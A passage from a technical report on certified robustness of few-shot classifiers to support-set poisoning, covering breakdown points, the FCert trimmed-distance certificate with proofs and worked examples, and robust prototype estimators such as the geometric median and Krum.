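The breakdown point also does not measure how far an estimate moves when it survives a replacement. Rousseeuw gives the largest possible shift of the median for a large standard Gaussian sample with contamination $\varepsilon$ as $\Phi^{-1}\big(1/(2-2\varepsilon)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the Gaussian cumulative distribution function. This is 0.32 standard deviations at 20% contamination, 0.97 at 40% and 2.06 at 49%. He adds that the median has the smallest worst-case shift of any estimator that shifts by the same amount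 as the data. A certificate depends more on this worst-case shift than on the breakdown point, because the label is safe only if the shift is too small to close the gap between two classes.

### Why no method survives half

An estimator that always returns 10 never breaks down. To rule out such cases, statisticians require that adding a constant to every value adds the same constant to the estimate. Rousseeuw states that under this kind of condition the breakdown point cannot exceed about one half, because beyond that fraction the outliers cannot be distinguished from the regular values.

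To see why, suppose a list $x$ has an even number of values, and let $x + L$ be a copy with every value shifted by $L$. A third list that takes its first half from $x$ and its second half from $x + L$ differs from each of them in half its places. If replacing half the values could change the estimate only by a bounded amount, the estimate on the mixed list would be within a fixed distance of the estimates on both $x$ and $x + L$. But those two estimates are $L$ apart, and $L$ can be arbitrarily large.

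The same construction works for classification, where the condition is that the classifier gives correct labels on clean data. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, with four support samples each. In one clean support set, class A consists of four sparrows and class B of four finches. In another, the user has named the classes the other way round, so that A holds the finches and B the sparrows. An attacker who starts from the first set can replace two sparrows in A with finches and two finches in B with sparrows. An attacker who starts from the second set can arrive at exactly the same result:

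| Support set | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| First clean set | 4 sparrows | 4 finches |
| Second clean set | 4 finches | 4 sparrows |
| Poisoned set, reachable from both | 2 sparrows, 2 finches | 2 finches, 2 sparrows |

The query is a new sparrow. Its correct label is A if the first set was the original and B if the second was. A rule given only the poisoned set and the query gives the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one of them. A rule that chooses at random is still wrong with probability at least one half in one of the cases, because its chances of answering A and of answering B add up to at most one.

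In general, no rule can be correct and certified on both clean sets when the per-class budget is $K/2$ or more. No method can therefore withstand a per-class budget above $\lfloor (K-1)/2 \rfloor$, which is also the number of replacements the median survives.

The proof does not rule out every certificate under a total budget. The two clean sets differ in all $2K$ places, so the attacker needs $K$ alterations to reach a set halfway between them. With five samples per class, the proof rules out certificates for five altered samples in total but not for three or four, even if all of them fall in one class. The proof also assumes that the support set is the only evidence about which class is which. A rule that also uses the class names, such as "sparrow" and "finch", could tell the two clean sets apart.

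### The plain mean with unit-length features

The results so far assume that an altered value can lie anywhere. The definition in *Breakdown and Groups* requires estimates that can be arbitrarily far apart, which is impossible when the classifier rescales every feature vector to length one, because two such vectors are at most 2 apart. The mean of unit vectors is also bounded, so even the plain prototype classifier then has a weak certificate.

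The following certificate is a derivation made here, not a published result, and it needs only the triangle inequality. If an attacker alters $T$ of the $K$ unit vectors in a class, each alteration moves one vector by at most 2, so the prototype moves by at most

$$\lVert p_c' - p_c \rVert \le \frac{2T}{K}$$

The distance from the query to that prototype changes by no more than this. Under a per-class budget of $T$, the attacker can increase the distance to the predicted class $\hat y$ by up to $2T/K$ and reduce the distance to a rival class by up to $2T/K$. The label therefore stays the same whenever

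$$\min_{c \ne \hat y}\lVert g(x) - p_c \rVert - \lVert g(x) - p_{\hat y} \rVert > \frac{4T}{K}$$

Under a total budget, the attacker must divide the $T$ alterations between the two classes, and a gap of more than $2T/K$ is enough. The classifier must rescale the support vectors before averaging them and use the average without changing it.

Wang and colleagues say that the prototype classifier cannot provide certified guarantees. This is true if features can have unlimited length, but the claim is too strong if they are rescaled.

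The certificate's usefulness depends on the size of the gap. Suppose the query has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with every sample of its own class and 0.5 with every sample of the nearest rival, and that samples of the same class have a similarity of 0.8 with one another. With five samples per class, the query is at a distance of 0.49 from its own prototype and 0.92 from the rival's, a gap of 0.43. This is too small to certify the query against one altered sample per class, which requires a gap of more than 0.8, but just large enough for one altered sample in total, which requires 0.4. With 15 samples per class, the gap is 0.44, which is enough for one altered sample per class or three in total.

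The bound is loose because it allows the attacker to replace each vector with its exact opposite, and an encoder may not produce such a vector for any real image. The bound is still consistent with the ceiling of one half. A per-class budget of $K/2$ would require a gap of more than 2, which is impossible because a unit-length query is never more than 2 from an average of unit vectors. For $K = 2$, where the median tolerates no altered samples, the plain mean can certify one altered sample in total if the gap is greater than 1. Such a gap requires a query very close to its own class and a rival class at nearly a right angle to it or beyond.

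## Trimming the distances to the query

The plain mean gives only a weak certificate because every altered vector stays in the average, however far out it lies. A trimmed mean would drop the extremes, but it is hard to say which of five feature vectors are extreme, since a vector can be large in one coordinate and small in another. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem with FCert, which trims the distances to the query instead. These are single numbers, so they are easy to sort.

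### The classifier

FCert uses the same feature vectors as the prototype classifier but never averages them. For each class, it computes the distance from the query to each of the $K$ support samples and sorts the results in ascending order, so that $d_1^c \le d_2^c \le \dots \le d_K^c$. It then takes their trimmed mean with trim count $m$, which Wang and colleagues call the robust distance of the class:

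$$R^c = \frac{1}{K-2m}\sum_{i=m+1}^{K-m} d_i^c$$

The query gets the label of the class with the smallest robust distance.

By default $m$ is as large as possible, $\lfloor (K-1)/2 \rfloor$, so the robust distance is the median of the $K$ distances. In the bird task $m$ is then 2, and FCert compares the species by the distance from the query to each one's third-nearest photograph.

Dropping the largest distances protects against an attacker who replaces a sparrow with a car, which would make a real sparrow seem far from its own class. Dropping the smallest protects against feature collision, in which a finch photograph is altered so that its features nearly match those of a sparrow query. However, FCert also drops unpoisoned near-matches, such as another photograph of the bird in the query, because their distances look the same as those of a collision.

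FCert adds almost no computation. In Wang and colleagues' tests on bird photographs with CLIP features, it took 7.63 milliseconds to prepare the support set and 0.36 milliseconds to classify a query. The prototype classifier took 8.66 and 0.34 milliseconds for the same steps, while the linear probe took 112.30 milliseconds to train. FCert needs only feature vectors from the encoder, so it also works with encoders that companies offer only as an online service. Wang and colleagues ran it on newsgroup posts, using text vectors from Google's PaLM-2 and from OpenAI.

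### Mean distance and distance to the mean

Even without trimming, FCert is not quite the prototype classifier. Write $q$ for the query's feature vector and $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for the support vectors of a class with mean $p_c$. FCert uses squared Euclidean distance by default, and with $m = 0$ its robust distance is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lVert q - z_i\rVert^2 = \lVert q - p_c\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lVert z_i - p_c\rVert^2$$

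This follows from writing $q - z_i$ as $(q - p_c) - (z_i - p_c)$ and expanding the square. The cross terms sum to zero because deviations from a mean sum to zero. The prototype classifier minimises the first term on the right. The second is the spread of the class around its own mean, which counts against the class whatever the query is.

Suppose five cat vectors lie on a line at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and five dog vectors at 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16. The prototypes are at 0 and 10, so the prototype classifier labels a query at 5.5 "dog". The cats have a spread of 0.5 and the dogs a spread of 18, so the mean squared distance to the query is 30.25 + 0.5 = 30.75 for the cats and 20.25 + 18 = 38.25 for the dogs. Classifying by this distance changes the label to "cat". The boundary moves from 5 to about 5.9, which shrinks the region assigned to dogs, the class with the more varied photographs.

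With $m = 2$ the label in this example goes back to "dog", because the median distance is 5.5 to the cats and 4.5 to the dogs. But trimming usually will not remove the effect in a real feature space. In hundreds of dimensions, a sample's deviation from its class mean is often nearly perpendicular to the line from the mean to the query. The squared deviation then adds to almost every distance in the class, including the middle ones.

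If the encoder's vectors all have length one, the mean squared distance is $2 - 2\,q^\top p_c$. Without trimming, FCert therefore picks the class whose samples have the highest average cosine similarity to the query. Lai and colleagues define the prototype classifier in this form, so their version is equivalent to FCert at $m = 0$.

The samples that FCert drops also depend on the query. A photograph of a sparrow in flight may be the nearest sample to one query, the farthest from another and the middle one for a third. No single point therefore represents the class. This seems to matter little on clean data, where Wang and colleagues found that FCert was about as accurate as prototype classifiers and linear probes on three image benchmarks.

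### How far an attacker can move the robust distance

Altering a support sample changes only the distance from the query to that sample. An attacker who alters $T$ samples of a class can therefore change at most $T$ of its $K$ distances. The proof assumes the attacker can set these distances to any values, so it holds however the attacker alters the images.

As long as $T \le m$, the highest and lowest robust distances that the attacker can reach are

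$$\overline{R}^c(T) = \frac{1}{K-2m}\sum_{i=m+1+T}^{K-m+T} d_i^c, \qquad \underline{R}^c(T) = \frac{1}{K-2m}\sum_{i=m+1-T}^{K-m-T} d_i^c$$

The averaging window keeps its width of $K - 2m$ and slides $T$ places up or down the sorted list of clean distances. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the distances are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the trim count is 1, so the clean robust distance is 3, the average of 2, 3 and 4. An attacker who alters one sample can change the 1 to 5 or more, which moves the window to 3, 4 and 5 and raises the average to 4. Changing the 5 to 1,000 would have no effect, since FCert drops the largest value. Changing the 3 to 1,000 would leave 2, 4 and 5 in the window, for an average of only 3.67.

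Wang and colleagues prove the upper bound with an exchange argument. They change any supposedly optimal attack step by step into the one just described, checking that no step lowers the robust distance.

The first step is to determine which distances an attack should replace. Suppose the attack leaves one of the $T$ smallest distances, $d_i$, unchanged and replaces a larger one, $d_j$. A second attack could put the same false value in place of $d_i$ and leave $d_j$ unchanged. Its poisoned list would be the same as the first, except that it would contain $d_j$ instead of the smaller $d_i$. Raising one entry of a list cannot lower the value at any position in its sorted order, so the second attack does at least as well. Repeating the swap leads to an attack that replaces exactly the $T$ smallest distances.

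Raising a false value that is below $d_K$ up to $d_K$ cannot lower the average, for the same reason. Raising it beyond $d_K$ has no further effect, because the $T$ false values are then the largest in the list, and FCert drops the $m \ge T$ largest. The best attack therefore leaves the honest distances $d_{T+1}, \dots, d_K$ followed by $T$ false ones. FCert drops the $m$ smallest values, so the window starts at $d_{m+1+T}$. The $m$ largest values it drops are the $T$ false ones and $m - T$ honest ones, so the window ends at $d_{K-m+T}$.

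The lower bound follows by reversing the order. Lai and colleagues prove it more briefly, using only the fact that raising an entry never lowers a trimmed sum. The upper bound can also be proved by counting positions. Of the $i + T$ smallest clean distances, at least $i$ remain unchanged after the attack, so the $i$-th smallest distance afterwards is at most $d_{i+T}$. Averaging over the positions in the window gives this bound.

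### The conditions for the two budgets

Let $\hat y$ be the label that FCert gives to the query. Under a per-class budget, the attacker can push the predicted class as far away as possible and pull every rival as close as possible, all at once. The label is certified at $T$ if

$$\overline{R}^{\hat y}(T) < \underline{R}^{c}(T) \quad \text{for every } c \ne \hat y$$

Under a total budget the attacker has to divide the alterations. To make a rival $c$ win, they must raise the robust distance of $\hat y$, lower that of $c$, or do some of both. Altering a third class changes neither of these, so it wastes budget. If the attacker spends $t$ alterations on the predicted class, $T - t$ remain for the rival, and the condition becomes

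$$\overline{R}^{\hat y}(t) < \underline{R}^{c}(T-t) \quad \text{for every } c \ne \hat y \text{ and every } t = 0, 1, \dots, T$$

The certified poisoning size $T^*$ is the largest $T$ up to $m$ that meets the condition. Wang and colleagues find it by binary search, which works because a larger budget can only widen the attacker's range, so once the condition fails, it also fails for every larger $T$. The search starts with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of $m$ on $T^*$. Each step tests the budget halfway between the bounds, rounded up. If that budget meets the condition, it becomes the new lower bound; otherwise, the upper bound drops to one less than that budget. The search ends when the bounds meet at $T^*$.

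With 15 samples per class, $m$ is at most 7, so binary search needs at most three tests. With five samples per class, there are only two budgets to try, so binary search saves nothing. Each test for the total budget takes $(T+1)(C-1)$ comparisons, or 112 for 15 classes and $T = 7$. The code released by Wang and colleagues has a separate mode for each budget.

### A worked example

Suppose a query in a 5-shot task has the following distances to the class that FCert predicts and to its nearest rival.

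| | Nearest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Rival class | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

With $m = 2$, the window is one place wide. The robust distances are 0.40 and 0.80, and each alteration moves the window by one place.

| Samples altered in the class | Highest robust distance, predicted class | Lowest robust distance, rival class |
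|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

For a per-class budget, the two numbers to compare are in the same row. With one altered sample in each class, the numbers are 0.50 and 0.70, so the label is safe. With two, they are 0.60 and 0.55, so the rival can win. The certified poisoning size is therefore 1 sample per class.

A total budget of 2 can be split between the two classes in three ways. If both altered samples are in the predicted class, the comparison is 0.60 against 0.80. One in each class gives 0.50 against 0.70, and two in the rival class give 0.40 against 0.55. The predicted class stays closer in all three cases, so the certified poisoning size is 2, the most that FCert can give with five samples per class.

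When $K$ is odd and $m$ takes its default value, the label survives $T$ alterations per class if the $(m+1+T)$-th nearest sample of the predicted class is closer to the query than the $(m+1-T)$-th nearest sample of any other class. At the maximum, $T = m$, this compares the farthest sample of the predicted class with the nearest sample of any other. A query in the bird task therefore gets a per-class certificate of 2 only if all five photographs of the predicted species are closer to it than all twenty of the others. In the example, the farthest photograph of the predicted species is at distance 0.60 and the nearest of the others is at 0.55, so the per-class certificate is 1.

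The proof does not assume that the encoder separates the classes well, but the certificates are larger when it does. Better encoders should therefore raise certified accuracy without any change to the method. Wang and colleagues say that FCert certified more than the older methods they tried because of the quality of the feature vectors.

### How tight the certificate is

According to Wang and colleagues, the certified size is exact, because there is always an attack with $T^* + 1$ altered samples that changes the label or produces a tie.

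When $T^*$ is below $m$, the attack is remarkably simple. To raise the robust distance of the predicted class to its upper bound, the attacker replaces samples in the middle of the sorted list with copies of the farthest sample in that class. To lower the rival's to its lower bound, they use copies of the rival's nearest sample. In the worked example, a per-class budget of 2 allows these changes:

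| | Clean distances | After the attack | New robust distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 | 0.30, 0.35, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Rival class | 0.55, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 1.00 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.90, 1.00 | 0.55 |

The label changes to the rival's. Every photograph in the poisoned set is a real, correctly labelled picture of its species, and the attacker has computed no gradients. A user looking through the images would notice exact duplicates, but slightly different crops of the same two photographs would probably have a similar effect. The bounds for $T \le m$ therefore describe a practical attack and do not depend on unusual inputs that an encoder might never produce.

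The condition requires a strict inequality, so a tie is not certified. If the rival's nearest sample in the example were at 0.60 instead of 0.55, two alterations per class would make the two robust distances equal. The certified size would still be 1, although the predicted label could stay the same if the classifier broke ties in its favour. Exact ties should be rare with real feature vectors. The published pseudo-code for the total budget counts a tie as a success, so it is slightly more lenient than the theorem.

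The gap is larger when $T^*$ equals $m$. The sliding-window formula does not apply to $m + 1$ alterations, and copies of existing samples no longer resolve it. Wang and colleagues note that the upper bound can be arbitrarily large in this case, because one false distance remains in the average and the attacker can make it as large as they like. This is true of squared Euclidean distance between unrestricted vectors, but cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity, never exceeds 2.

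Suppose there are two classes with five samples each, the trim count is 1, and the cosine distance from the query is 0.1 to every sample of its own class and 0.9 to every sample of the other. FCert reports a certified size of 1 under a total budget, because it never looks beyond $m$. An attacker with two alterations has three ways to divide them:

- Raising two distances in the predicted class to 2 leaves 0.1, 0.1 and 2 in the window, for an average of 0.73. This is still below 0.9.
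- Lowering two of the rival's distances to 0 leaves 0, 0.9 and 0.9, for an average of 0.6. This is still above 0.1.
- Altering one sample in each class has no effect, because FCert drops both false distances.

No attack with two alterations changes this label or produces a tie, so the certificate is not tight here. The user could certify against both alterations by setting $m$ to 2. Lai and colleagues instead derive bounds for budgets above the trim count when the distance has a maximum.

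At the default trim count, the gap closes for odd $K$ even if distances are bounded. Wang and colleagues do not use the following argument. The attacker replaces $m + 1$ of the rival's samples with copies of the query, which the threat model permits. These copies are at distance 0 and form a majority of the class, so the median is 0 and the rival wins or, at worst, ties. In the worked example, three copies of the query turn the rival's distances into 0, 0, 0, 0.55 and 0.70, so a total budget of 3 is enough to change that label.

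When $K$ is even, certification against $m + 1$ alterations can still be possible at the largest trim count, because $m + 1$ copies of the query fill only one of the two middle places. This seems to help little in practice. When Lai and colleagues tested their basic method and FCert with ten samples per class, neither certified any query against five alterations, one more than the largest possible trim count.

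The theorem also concerns only FCert's own rule, and another classifier may have a larger certified size on the same query. With five samples per class, the plain mean of unit-length vectors can certify three altered samples in total if the rival prototype is more than 1.2 farther from the query than the predicted one. A query that is 0.1 from its own prototype and 1.41 from the rival's, which is roughly at a right angle to the query, meets this condition. FCert cannot certify more than two alterations for that query, so trimming does not always give the larger certificate, although such wide separation is unusual.

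### Choosing the trim count and the distance

Wang and colleagues varied $m$ in 5-way 5-shot tasks under a per-class budget. Clean accuracy stayed about the same, and certified accuracy rose with $m$. Lai and colleagues also found that the largest trim count gave the best combination of clean and certified accuracy in their extension of FCert. So the median's loss of efficiency on Gaussian data does not seem to carry over to the ranking of classes, at least on these benchmarks. However, Wang and colleagues used only 100 queries in the 5-way setting (20 random tasks with one query per class), so a difference of two or three percentage points could be chance.

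FCert cannot certify budgets above $m$, so a larger $m$ extends the range it can cover. A larger $m$ can also help at budgets that a smaller one already covers. When $T = m$, the window reaches the end of the list and includes the most extreme honest distance. Suppose the farthest sample of the predicted class in the worked example were an unusual photograph at 1.20 instead of 0.60. With $m = 1$ and one alteration per class, the upper bound for the predicted class is the average of 0.40, 0.50 and 1.20, which is 0.70. The rival's lower bound is the average of 0.55, 0.70 and 0.80, which is 0.68, so the certificate fails. With $m = 2$, the unusual photograph does not affect the upper bound, which is 0.50. The rival's lower bound is 0.70, so the certificate holds.

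For some queries, trimming with $m = 1$ can certify a label that the median cannot. If the predicted class had distances of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.75 and 0.76, the median's upper bound after one alteration would be 0.75, which is above the rival's 0.70. With $m = 1$ the upper bound would be 0.64, and the label would be certified. A sudden jump between consecutive distances can affect the median more than an average over three distances. The experiments suggest that such cases are less common than those in which the median does better.

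Wang and colleagues also report that the choice of distance makes little difference. With five samples and $m = 2$, some choices cannot make any difference, because every robust distance and every bound is a single distance from the list, and the method only checks which of two such distances is smaller. Replacing Euclidean distance with its square changes the numbers but not their order, so every label and certificate stays the same. The same holds for cosine distance if the vectors have length one, because it is then half the squared Euclidean distance. The choice can matter only when the new distance puts the samples in a different order, or when the window is wide enough for FCert to average several distances.

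### Weighting the distances that remain

FCert gives equal weight to all the distances it keeps. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each distance in proportion to the cosine similarity between its support sample and the query. They tested both versions on bird photographs in a 15-way 15-shot task with $m = 5$, against an attack that altered $T$ samples in every class. The table gives accuracy under that attack.

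| Samples altered per class | Equal weights | Similarity weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.980 | 0.982 |
| 2 | 0.974 | 0.970 |
| 4 | 0.940 | 0.935 |
| 6 | 0.536 | 0.407 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

With up to four altered samples per class, the two versions differ by no more than half a percentage point. Six exceeds the trim count, so one false distance per class can remain among the five that FCert averages. In a rival class, that distance belongs to an image that the attacker has moved close to the query, and the similarity weights increase its influence. The weights also reduce the influence of a distant false sample in the query's own class, but on balance the variant did worse. When eight of the 15 samples in each class are altered, the attacker has a majority and both versions fail completely.

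The drop at six altered samples comes partly from the choice of $m$. The default for 15 samples is 7, which would have kept six within the range that FCert can certify. The figures also come from one particular attack, so they show only that accuracy can fall at least this far.

Equal weights are also preferable because the exchange argument requires that raising a distance never lowers the average, and similarity weights break this rule. Suppose two remaining samples are at cosine distances of 0.2 and 0.9, with weights of 0.8 and 0.1, which gives a weighted average of 0.28. If the attacker moves the farther sample to 1.0, its weight drops to zero and the average falls to 0.2. The most damaging false value is therefore no longer necessarily the largest or the smallest, so a certificate for the weighted version would need a different proof.

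## Robust class prototypes and other estimators

FCert compares distances without computing a prototype. An alternative is to keep the prototype classifier but replace the mean with an estimate that a few altered vectors cannot move far. Wang and colleagues leave other robust statistics for future work.

A certificate for such a classifier needs a region guaranteed to contain the prototype of class $c$ after $T$ alterations. The label is safe if the farthest point of the predicted class's region is closer to the query than the nearest point of any other class's region. One advantage over FCert is that the classifier computes each prototype once and reuses it for every query. However, the median has several generalisations to vectors, and they behave differently in the hundreds of dimensions that encoders produce.

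### Trimming each coordinate separately

The simplest generalisation takes the median or trimmed mean of each coordinate separately across the $K$ samples. With the largest trim count, the trimmed mean withstands two altered samples out of five and four out of ten, like the median of single numbers.

The following certificate is a derivation made here, not a published result. FCert's sliding-window bounds hold for any list of numbers. Applied to the $K$ values of coordinate $j$ in class $c$, they give a lowest value $L_j^c(T)$ and a highest value $U_j^c(T)$ for that coordinate of the prototype, as long as $T \le m$. Together, the intervals between these values form a box. The largest and smallest squared distances from the query $q$ to points of the box are sums over the coordinates:

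$$F_c(T)^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{d}\max\{(q_j - L_j^c)^2,\, (U_j^c - q_j)^2\}, \qquad N_c(T)^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{d}\max\{L_j^c - q_j,\; q_j - U_j^c,\; 0\}^2$$

Under a per-class budget, the label $\hat y$ is certified if $F_{\hat y}(T) < N_c(T)$ for every other class $c$. Under a total budget, $F_{\hat y}(t) < N_c(T-t)$ must hold for every such $c$ and every split $t$ from 0 to $T$.

The box's size is a problem. If each side has half-length $h$, a corner lies $h\sqrt d$ from the centre, which is about $22.6h$ for $d = 512$. Rescaling the vectors to length one shrinks the coordinates, so the box does not grow with $d$, but it remains a fixed fraction of the spread of the class however large $d$ is.

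The box also includes prototypes that the attacker cannot produce, because it is computed as if the attacker could replace a different photograph in each coordinate. To raise the median of five values, an attacker must replace one of the three lowest. A given sparrow photograph is among the three lowest in only about three fifths of the coordinates, so replacing it cannot raise the median in the others.

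The coordinate-wise median also depends on the choice of axes, and it can lie outside the convex hull of the points. For $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, it is the origin, which is not in the triangle they form.

### The geometric median

The geometric median, also called the spatial median, avoids the axes altogether. It is the point with the smallest total distance to the support vectors:

$$\tilde p_c = \arg\min_{p}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lVert p - z_i^c\rVert$$

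For single numbers, the geometric median is the ordinary median. Unlike the mean, it does not square the distances, so a distant vector influences it less. It also tolerates two altered samples out of five and four out of ten. *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces* (Minsker, 2013) shows that the geometric median always lies within the convex hull of the points, so it cannot fall outside the triangle in the example above.

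Minsker also proves the lemma that makes a certificate possible. If all but a share $\alpha < 1/2$ of the points lie within a distance $r$ of some point $z$, then

$$\lVert \tilde p - z\rVert \le \frac{(1-\alpha)\,r}{\sqrt{1-2\alpha}}$$

The proof works like a tug of war in which every support vector pulls the prototype towards itself with the same force, however far away it is. At the minimum the pulls cancel. Suppose $T$ of the $K$ vectors are false, the honest ones lie within $r$ of $z$, and the prototype is at a distance $D > r$ from $z$. Seen from the prototype, the honest vectors all lie in nearly the same direction as $z$, and each pulls towards $z$ with a force of at least $\sqrt{1 - r^2/D^2}$. The false vectors can pull the other way with a combined force of at most $T$. The pulls can therefore cancel only if

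$$(K-T)\sqrt{1 - r^2/D^2} \le T$$

Solving for $D$ gives Minsker's bound with $\alpha = T/K$. The number of dimensions does not appear in it. The table gives the factor that multiplies $r$.

| Altered samples $T$ | $K = 5$ | $K = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.033 | 1.006 |
| 2 | 1.342 | 1.033 |
| 3 | no bound | 1.107 |
| 4 | no bound | 1.342 |

A simpler argument in *Sharp Concentration Bounds for Bundle-Valued Statistics on Manifolds* (2026) gives $r/(2\alpha' - 1)$, where $\alpha'$ is the share of unaltered samples. With three altered samples out of ten, the factor multiplying $r$ is 2.5 instead of 1.107, so the choice of lemma matters a good deal.

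The step from the lemma to a certificate is again a derivation made here. Write $C_T$ for the factor in the table. The attacker chooses which honest samples remain, so $r$ has to cover all $K$ clean vectors. One obvious choice is to centre a ball on the clean mean $p_c$ and let $r_c$ be the distance to the farthest clean vector. Under a per-class budget, the label is certified if

$$\lVert q - p_c\rVert - \lVert q - p_{\hat y}\rVert > C_T\,(r_{\hat y} + r_c) \quad\text{for every } c \ne \hat y$$

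This version is weak. In the earlier example with unit-length features, the cosine similarity is 0.8 both between samples of the same class and between the query and its own class, and 0.5 between the query and the nearest rival. With ten samples per class, every sample is 0.424 from its class mean, and the query is 0.469 from its own prototype and 0.906 from the rival's. The gap of 0.437 is well short of the 0.854 needed to tolerate one altered sample per class. The plain mean needs a gap of only 0.4 for the same budget, so the robust prototype would have the smaller certificate.

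The lemma holds for every $z$, however, and the two classes can use different ones. For the predicted class the best choice in this example is the query itself, which gives

$$\lVert q - \tilde p_{\hat y}\rVert \le C_T \max_i \lVert q - z_i^{\hat y}\rVert$$

For a rival class, a good centre lies beyond its prototype, on the far side from the query. Any such point $z$ gives a valid lower bound:

$$\lVert q - \tilde p_c\rVert \ge \lVert q - z\rVert - C_T \max_i \lVert z - z_i^c\rVert$$

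With $T = 3$, the query is 0.632 from each sample of its own class, so that class's prototype stays within $1.107 \times 0.632 = 0.700$ of the query. A point 0.894 beyond the rival's clean prototype is 1.800 from the query and 0.990 from each rival sample. The rival's prototype therefore stays within $1.107 \times 0.990$ of that point, and at least $1.800 - 1.107 \times 0.990 = 0.704$ from the query. Since 0.704 is slightly more than 0.700, the label is certified against three altered samples per class.

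A strict proof must also allow for numerical error, because the geometric median has no closed formula and software approximates it in steps. Minsker and Strawn (2023), in *The Geometric Median and Applications to Robust Mean Estimation*, point out that most theory bounds how close the total distance is to its minimum, not how close the computed point is to the true median. They give a stopping rule that guarantees a bound on the distance to the true median. The remaining error would have to be added to each region.

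### Comparison with trimmed distances

The table continues this example for budgets up to four altered samples per class, the most that any method can tolerate when each class has ten samples. Each cell gives the upper bound for the predicted class, followed by the lower bound for the rival. The label can be certified only if the first is smaller. The last column also assumes that $d$ is large and that individual coordinates are roughly Gaussian.

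| Altered per class | Trimmed distances (FCert) | Geometric median | Coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.632 / 1.000 | 0.636 / 0.858 | 0.57 / 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.632 / 1.000 | 0.653 / 0.796 | 0.68 / 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.632 / 1.000 | 0.700 / 0.704 | 0.81 / 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.632 / 1.000 | 0.849 / 0.526 | 1.00 / 0.53 |

FCert certifies the label against four altered samples per class, the geometric median against three and the coordinate-wise median against two. All ten distances in a class are equal, so the average over FCert's window is the same at every position and FCert's bounds do not change.

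In many dimensions, real distances are nearly equal. If each coordinate of each sample varies independently around its class centre with standard deviation $s$, a typical sample is $s\sqrt d$ from the centre. The coordinate-wise box has sides proportional to $s$, so its half-diagonal is also proportional to $s\sqrt d$. The squared distances from the query to the samples of its own class average about $2ds^2$, with a standard deviation of only about $s^2\sqrt{6d}$. For $d = 512$ and $s = 1$, the average is 1,024 and the standard deviation is 55. The variation within the class adds nearly the same amount to every distance, and FCert's certificate depends only on the small differences that remain.

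Under this model, certifying a typical query against three altered samples out of ten in each class requires a minimum separation between the two class centres. With 512 coordinates, this minimum for FCert is about 0.4 times the typical distance from a sample to its centre. The geometric-median certificate needs a little under 2 times that distance, and the box needs about 2.2 times. As coordinates are added, FCert's requirement falls roughly as $d^{-1/4}$, while the box's stays the same.

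The coordinates of real features are correlated, so this overstates FCert's advantage. If the features vary as though they had 50 independent coordinates, FCert needs a separation of about 0.8, which is still less than half of what the other two need.

Reducing each class to scalar distances gives sharper results partly because it discards information that the attacker could otherwise exploit. A distance can only go up or down, whereas a prototype can move in any of 512 directions, and a bound on its movement has to cover them all, including those that hardly affect its distance to the query. Sorting also gives the exact worst case up to the trim count, while both regions include points that no attack can reach. The robust prototypes may therefore withstand more than these certificates prove, and a tighter analysis could close some of the gap.

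### Choosing one sample, averaging groups and filtering

The medoid is the support vector with the smallest total distance to the others. It is easy to compute and always the feature vector of an actual image in the support set. It breaks down only when half the samples are false, but a single false sample can still do a lot of harm. In a high-dimensional class, two honest samples are about 1.4 times as far from each other as either is from the centre. If an attacker places a false vector at right angles to the honest variation, within a typical sample's distance of the centre, it is closer to the honest samples than they are to one another, so it becomes the medoid. One altered sample out of ten can move the geometric median in that direction by only about a ninth of a typical sample's distance from the centre.

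Krum comes from distributed machine learning, where it picks one of several model updates when some computers may be sending false ones. Applied to support vectors, it scores each vector by the sum of squared distances to its $K - T - 2$ nearest neighbours and picks the one with the lowest score. It needs $K \ge 2T + 3$, so it allows one altered sample out of five and three out of ten, fewer than the median allows in both cases. The user must also choose $T$ in advance.

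Comparing the score of a selected altered vector with that of a clean one gives certificates for both the medoid and Krum (also derived in this report). If all clean vectors lie within $r$ of $z$ and three out of ten vectors are altered, the medoid stays within $5.5r$ of $z$ and Krum's choice within about $3.6r$. Both bounds are much looser than the geometric median's $1.107r$.

Median-of-means divides the samples into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. It suits data with occasional extreme values, because averaging within groups reduces ordinary noise and the median then limits the influence of bad groups. But one altered sample can corrupt a whole group's average. Minsker and Strawn define the method with at least two samples per group, so five samples give at most two groups, too few for the median to exclude a corrupted one. Ten samples give at most five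 groups, enough to tolerate two corrupted ones. Minsker's lemma applies to the group averages, so it provides a certificate, but only up to those numbers of altered samples.

The usual error guarantees for median-of-means are also unattainable. For 90% confidence, Minsker's theorem requires eight groups and therefore at least 16 samples. Even then, it bounds the error by 4.5 times the typical distance of a sample from the mean, which is too loose to help identify the closest class. Minsker also shows that the geometric version has a better bound than the version that takes the median of each coordinate from 165 dimensions upwards at 90% confidence, but only from 15,806 upwards at 99%. With 512-dimensional features, which version has the better guarantee therefore depends on the confidence required.

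Spectral filtering aims for an error that does not grow with dimension. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) introduced algorithms of this kind. In outline, a filter finds the direction in which the data vary most. If the variation there is greater than clean data should produce, the filter removes the points farthest out in that direction and repeats the check. Once no direction shows excess variation, it averages the remaining points. This can catch false samples that are shifted slightly in every coordinate, which coordinate-wise trimming would miss.

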